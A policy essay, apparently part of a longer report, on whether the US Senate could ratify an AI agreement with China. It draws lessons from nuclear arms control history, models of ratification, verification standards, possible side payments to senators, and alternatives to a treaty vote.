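Clinton had offered safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty too. In 1995, before negotiators finished the text, he promised to fund a program that would keep American warheads reliable through computer simulation and laboratory experiments. By the time the Senate considered the treaty, the weapons laboratories were already receiving billions of dollars a year, so skeptical senators did not need to vote yes to get the money.

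Helms kept the treaty in his committee for two years and demanded that the Senate first consider the Kyoto agreement on climate change and changes to the ABM Treaty. Kyl used the time to get senators to commit to voting against it. When Democrats pressed for a vote in the fall of 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered one within days, and they accepted although they did not have the votes to approve the treaty. The directors of the weapons laboratories then gave testimony that both sides could quote, and opponents pointed to doubts about whether American sensors could detect very small explosions.

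Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting delay, but a few opponents refused to agree unless the treaty stayed off the agenda for the rest of his term. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty 48–51, with only four Republicans in favor. Bower (2008) notes that people considered the vote the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

Most of the opponents thought the United States might need to test again, and more money for simulation could not change that. But the 62 signatures suggest that a slower process might have produced a better result than rejection.

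### Why hawks pay less

The Senate approved the INF Treaty 93–5 under Reagan, START I 93–6 under George H. W. Bush and the Moscow Treaty 95–0 under George W. Bush. None of those presidents had to concede as much as Obama did for New START. Kennedy, Clinton and Obama won by smaller margins, and Carter never got a vote on SALT II.

*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) explains the pattern with a formal model. Most senators and voters know less about a treaty than the president does. A hawkish president who dislikes arms control is unlikely to submit a bad treaty, so the public takes his support as good evidence that the treaty is sound. A dovish president might submit a bad treaty because he likes arms control in general. He can overcome that doubt by getting well-informed legislators to endorse the treaty, but he may have to offer side payments in return, such as spending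 on weapons.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all possible treaties are good, and a senator will vote yes only if he is at least 75% sure that the one before him is. A hawkish president submits every good treaty and 10% of the bad ones, so a treaty from him has a 91% chance of being good. A dovish president submits every good treaty and 60% of the bad ones, so the chance is 63%, and the senator votes no. Now suppose a respected hawk in the Senate endorses 90% of the good treaties that the dove submits and 20% of the bad ones. His endorsement raises the chance to 88%, so the senator votes yes.

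The example also suggests a limit on side payments. If a generous payment led the hawk to endorse 60% of the bad treaties, his endorsement would raise the chance that a treaty is good only to 71%, and the senator would still vote no. Colleagues have to believe that the endorser likes the treaty itself and not just the payment. Clinton got such an endorsement in 1997 from Bob Dole, the former Republican leader he had just defeated for president.

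The record fits the theory only loosely. The Senate approved START II 87–4 under Clinton in 1996, but George H. W. Bush had negotiated it. The Chemical Weapons Convention was also negotiated under Bush, yet it got fewer votes. Party has also become hard to separate from hawkishness because, according to Fella and colleagues, hawkish views that once existed in both parties are increasingly concentrated among Republicans. Lissner expects polarization to make any treaty hard to approve, whoever proposes it.

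If the theory is right, an AI agreement with China would need the fewest concessions to the Senate under a president with Trump's reputation for toughness. Republicans who would suspect a Democrat of giving away the American lead might accept his word that he had kept it. Trump's support for selling Nvidia chips to China could weaken that advantage, because a senator might wonder whether he had signed for commercial reasons. He would also have to want an agreement, and in Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation," according to VOA.

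### How much verification is enough?

Senators who dislike a treaty seldom have to attack its purpose, because they can say it cannot be verified. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley relies on, shows that deciding how much risk of a missed violation to accept is a political judgment.

Washington had asked for as many as 20 inspections a year before the 1963 dispute over whether there should be three or seven. It lowered its number as seismology improved and as Kennedy looked for a compromise. Khrushchev thought American contacts had told him three would be enough, and felt deceived when Washington wanted more. Kennedy's advisers doubted that the Senate would accept many fewer than seven. The two governments left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, and the safeguards then guaranteed that those tests would continue.

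Officials have also changed the standard for verification. The Nixon and Carter administrations said it had to be "adequate." Reagan's officials called for "effective" verification, which sounded stricter, but Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defined it as detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A treaty can meet that definition even if small violations go unnoticed.

An AI agreement would face the same argument over numbers. Daley's questions include how large a secret run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. He warns that some demands will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements."

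Two reasonable-sounding amendments could cause this. In the earlier example of a country with a million chips, an inspector had to check 71 of them for a 90% chance of noticing that someone had removed enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose one senator asks for 99% confidence, which raises the number to 142. Another asks inspectors to detect runs of 10²⁴ operations, because better methods will make smaller runs dangerous. Together the amendments require about 14,400 checks, or 200 times as many as before. Both China and American companies would have to accept the extra access.

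The second senator would have a good point, since efficiency does rise, and that makes the tactic hard to answer. A president could reduce the danger by agreeing on a standard with leading senators before negotiations end. A formal group of senators observed the INF and START talks, which gave them time to raise objections while negotiators could still address them.

### What could a president offer for AI?

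The payments for New START went to factories that only the government would fund. American companies already build AI data centers with private money, so federal subsidies would probably win fewer votes. Senators would also want other things, some of which would undermine the agreement.

**Military AI.** The closest equivalent to the 1963 safeguards would be a promise to fund military AI up to the limits of the agreement. Under a declaration agreement, this would do little harm as long as the Pentagon declared its large training runs like everyone else. Under a compute cap, the money would go to whatever the cap didn't restrict, such as better training methods, longer reasoning and many runs just below the limit. The United States did something similar after the 1963 treaty, when it kept testing nuclear weapons underground because the treaty still allowed it.

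The earlier estimate was that a cap would slow the improvement of leading models to about 40% of its previous pace if efficiency tripled each year. If the payments doubled that yearly gain to sixfold, models would improve at about 66% of the previous pace, and the agreement would lose more than two-fifths of its effect. If the agreement were a halt rather than a cap, the same spending would contradict it.

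One of the 1963 safeguards, staying ready to resume the banned activity, would cost almost nothing under an AI agreement. The United States had to maintain ships, aircraft and a Pacific island to be ready to resume atmospheric tests. Companies that stopped training larger models would keep their chips to serve customers, and could quickly switch them back to training. That would reassure American senators, but China would know that the United States could resume sooner because it has more chips.

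**Data centers and energy.** Help with power plants and permits could attract senators whose states would gain jobs. It would also make cheating easier to hide, because there would be more chips to inspect. If the country in the example had five million chips instead of one million, an inspector would need about 360 checks instead of 71 to notice that 32,000 were missing.

Voters might not regard new data centers as a benefit either. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. Most of these voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A president who offered data centers in exchange for votes could lose some senators while gaining others.

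**Chip controls.** Tighter controls on chip sales to China would appeal to more senators than anything else on the list. In 2025 the Senate passed the rule that would have put American chip buyers first (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025), but Congress later dropped it. The pressure has grown since then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push, supported by the House leaders of both parties, to add new chip restrictions to this year's defense bill. One proposal would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

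The push followed reports that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese asset and was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Licensing records also showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

China would want the opposite, since it would probably demand relief from the controls in return for a cap or a halt. A president cannot allow chip sales to satisfy Beijing while blocking them to satisfy the Senate. If Congress bans the sales by law, he would need another act of Congress to offer them to China, and he could no longer win senators' votes by promising a ban they already had. Clinton faced the second problem in 1999, when senators already had the warhead program he was offering them.

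Congress spoiled a bargain with Moscow in a similar way in 1974. The Jackson–Vanik amendment made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, and Soviet leaders abandoned a trade agreement a few weeks later. Strict controls might still persuade China to negotiate if it expected an agreement to end them. But Congress would have to let the president lift the controls, and a permanent ban would make a promise to lift them hard to believe.

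**Pre-emption of state law.** AI companies would like one national rule to replace state rules. A treaty or federal statute already overrides conflicting state laws, but companies also want to stop states from adding rules on subjects the agreement does not cover. Broad pre-emption would appeal to some Republicans but lose the support of many Democrats. In 2025 Maria Cantwell of Washington led the effort to stop a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a leading House bill to override only state laws weaker than its own.

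A narrow version would not harm an international agreement. But incident notices depend on companies reporting incidents, and if Congress canceled state reporting rules without a good federal replacement, the government would have less information to pass on.

**Withdrawal and refusal rights.** A right to withdraw is easy to offer, since most arms control treaties already have one, but the length of the notice period matters more. If a country must give six months' notice and then needs 90 days to train a larger model, its rival has about nine months to prepare. With one month's notice, the rival has about four. A short notice period would probably be tolerable for a declaration agreement but would make a halt much less reassuring.

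Senators would probably also ask that the president be able to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a power Congress granted in the chemical weapons law. China would claim the same power. Most chemical plants do no military work, but the largest data centers may train models for both commercial customers and the military, so either government could find a reason to keep inspectors out of the sites that matter most.

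| Payment | Who might want it | Effect on a declaration agreement | Effect on a compute cap or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for military AI | Defense-minded senators in both parties | Little | Speeds up whatever the limit leaves free |
| Data centers and energy | Senators whose states would gain | More chips to check | More chips to check and more research |
| Tighter chip controls | Both parties | China might refuse | China would very likely refuse |
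| Pre-emption of state law | Some Republicans, AI companies | Little, if federal reporting rules are good | Little |
| Short notice for withdrawal | Skeptics of China | Little | Less warning that the limit will end |
| Right to refuse inspections | Defense-minded senators in both parties | Could make the declarations impossible to check | Could hide a banned run |

Jackson's demand would be harder to meet than any of these. In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers, so Moscow could eventually accept equality. A senator with his outlook today would want to preserve an American lead, and no ceiling would both do that and give China a good reason to sign.

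### The new Senate

Democrats will control 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 when the new Senate meets in January 2027, according to CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026).

If all 56 supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans, a quarter of them. About 31% of Republican senators voted for New START and about 7% for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, so a quarter is within the historical range, but 11 would be a lot for a Democratic president to win. Trump, who will be in office until January 2029, could start with Republican votes instead. If he kept 40 Republicans, he would need 27 Democrats.

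In September, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and 16 colleagues, all Democrats, urged Trump to negotiate an AI agreement with Xi. Their text, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, calls for standards on development and testing, human control of autonomous systems and "technological verification." IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause and cited the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a precedent.

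Seventeen is a quarter of the votes a treaty needs, and asking for talks is easier than voting for a finished text. Meanwhile, the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was pressing Trump to restrict China's access to chips. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer over Van Hollen. Nothing suggests that AI decided the contest, but Schumer, who will control the Senate's schedule, has put more public effort into chip controls than into an agreement.

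The clearest Republican statement came from Jim Banks of Indiana in May, before Trump met Xi in Beijing. In *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he took the dangers seriously and wrote that nobody had settled whether people could keep powerful AI under control. But he called an AI "grand bargain" or an AI equivalent of arms control naive, citing China's record of breaking commitments and the difficulty of monitoring.

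Banks proposed that the United States ask China to adopt a policy if the United States would benefit from adopting it alone, even knowing that China might cheat. Sharing some kinds of safety practice would pass this test, and telling China about an escaped AI agent might too. A compute cap would fail, because the main reason to accept one is that China accepts it too.

His test would have ruled out most of the agreements in this history. The United States would not have destroyed its medium-range missiles in 1987 if it had expected the Soviet Union to keep its own. The cuts George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 and the Moscow Treaty would have passed the test, because the United States had little use for those weapons. The test protects against cheating by excluding every case in which the United States would gain something from reciprocity.

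Other Republicans have mainly stressed competition. At a hearing on 30 September, Rick Scott of Florida said "we've got to continue to be competitive with AI," and Joni Ernst of Iowa, who is retiring, said "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece in RedState, quotes both senators and agrees with them.

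Josh Hawley of Missouri, who chaired that hearing, disagrees with most of his party about domestic rules. He wants to make companies liable when they recklessly design agents that cause harm. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a separate AI bill. But Hawley is suspicious of companies that want to slow down together. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he rejected giving them an antitrust exemption or any role in writing the rules, and said he did not know whether AI could threaten humanity. A president could not count on his vote for an agreement that AI companies had helped draft.

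Hostility to Beijing also doesn't reliably predict a senator's view of talks. In May, nine Republican and seven Democratic senators sponsored a resolution urging a tough line before the Beijing summit (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). One of the Democrats, Tammy Duckworth of Illinois, signed Van Hollen's letter four months later, but none of the Republicans did. Duckworth presumably sees no contradiction, much as American officials in the 1980s demanded inspections because they distrusted Moscow.

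### Bills on AI development

Congress has so far concentrated on domestic rules. The bill that comes closest to halting AI development is from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House version, which generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

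At the chip speed used earlier, a run of that size needs about 3,200 chips for 90 days, so the bill would cover smaller runs than a cap at 10²⁶ would. The pause would end when an American department was ready, whatever China did, so it would stop American companies without getting any restraint from China in return. Both versions are in committee, and a bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets has to be reintroduced.

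More modest proposals have a better chance. Three Democrats led by Mark Warner of Virginia have introduced an AI risk management and security bill, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Banks asked in August for closer federal oversight of unreleased models. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction.

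A law that made companies report large training runs and serious incidents to the government would supply much of what an agreement on incident notices or declarations needs. Senators could vote for it without trusting China. They would decide later whether to exchange any of the information, and by then the companies would be used to collecting it.

### Public opinion and the nuclear freeze

Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Neither figure shows what voters would think of a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centers. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it may have counted voters who were angry about electricity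 bills but had no view on superintelligence.

The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s had a much more specific demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Polls showed around 70% support. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982, and freeze measures won that fall in eight of the nine states that voted on them.

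Congress was harder to persuade. The House defeated a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982. It passed a weaker one 278–149 in May 1983, then voted later that month to release money for the MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze 58–40 that October, and Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. Support in polls had fallen sharply when questions mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat or stay ahead. Many people wanted a freeze only if it was safe, so Reagan could oppose this one by arguing that it was unsafe.

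The movement probably encouraged Reagan to negotiate and to speak more about peace, though historians disagree about how much. It did not win any arms limits over the president's opposition. There is no comparable national movement for an AI agreement with China. Public worry about AI could more easily lead to domestic safety laws, which don't need China's consent, and to pressure on a president to be seen talking to Beijing.

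### Ways around two-thirds

The simplest option for a president who cannot get 67 Senate votes is a political commitment, which requires no vote. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was one, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it was not a formal agreement. An incident notice could be a political commitment or an executive agreement like the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents.

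Such promises depend on who is president. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment too. Congress gave itself a chance to reject it, and 58 senators were ready to do so. They needed 60 to end debate, so Obama was able to keep the deal with the support of only 42. Trump abandoned it less than three years later.

A president who wanted to agree to a cap or a halt would have to deal with the 1961 statute, which requires a treaty or an act of Congress for arms limits. A lawyer for the president could argue that a commercial training run is not an armament. That argument gets weaker as the armed forces rely more on commercial models, because a limit on the companies then also limits the military. The Senate has also declared, for example when it approved New START, that arms limits belong in treaties, but its declaration does not override the statute, which also allows an act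 of Congress.

An act of Congress needs a majority in both houses, though in practice 60 senators must agree to end debate. With 56 Democrats in the Senate, four Republicans would have to join them, instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. Democrats also have a majority in the House, with at least 259 seats. The government would need a statute to enforce limits on companies in any case, so a treaty would require seven more senators.

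Those seven votes would add little legal protection, because a president can leave a treaty without asking the Senate. Whatever form the international agreement took, the statute that binds the companies would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless Congress had written it to lapse if the United States withdrew. The main advantage of a treaty would be political, because 67 votes would show a future president that both parties had supported the agreement.

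Congress could also let AI agreements take effect unless it objects, as it already does for civilian nuclear cooperation. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley have introduced a resolution to block Trump's nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, but they would need veto-proof majorities in both houses (Common Dreams, *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Under this procedure, 34 senators, the number needed to defeat a treaty, are enough to save an agreement. But Congress would first have to pass a law letting the president make AI agreements this way, and senators who distrust Trump or China would have little reason to vote for it.

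| Route | Votes needed | How it could end | AI agreement it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | None | Any president can drop it | Incident notice |
| Executive agreement without a vote | None, if no law or the 1961 statute requires one | A president can withdraw | Incident notice |
| Agreement that takes effect unless Congress objects | 60 senators and the House to create the procedure, then 34 senators to sustain a veto | A president can withdraw | Declaration agreement |
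| Agreement approved by statute | 60 senators and a House majority | A president can withdraw, but the domestic law remains | Declaration agreement or compute cap |
| Treaty | 67 senators, plus a statute to bind companies | A president can withdraw, but the domestic law remains | Compute cap or halt |
| Domestic law that depends on the rival's restraint | 60 senators and a House majority | Congress repeals it, or the rival breaks the condition | Compute cap |

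The last route has a good precedent. Russia announced a pause in nuclear testing in 1991, and Congress ordered one in 1992. The law allowed a few more tests until 1996 and none after that unless another country tested. George H. W. Bush disliked the restriction but signed the bill because it also funded a particle accelerator in Texas. The United States did not test a nuclear weapon in the following three decades, even though the Senate refused to make the ban permanent in 1999.

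Congress could write a compute limit the same way, so that it would lapse if China carried out a training run above the limit. But American officials would have to detect that run without any right to inspect, and they couldn't use seismometers, as they can for a Chinese nuclear test. The restraint was also easy to keep in 1992 because the United States had little need for new warhead designs. Under an AI limit, companies would have to give up models that they and the Pentagon still want.
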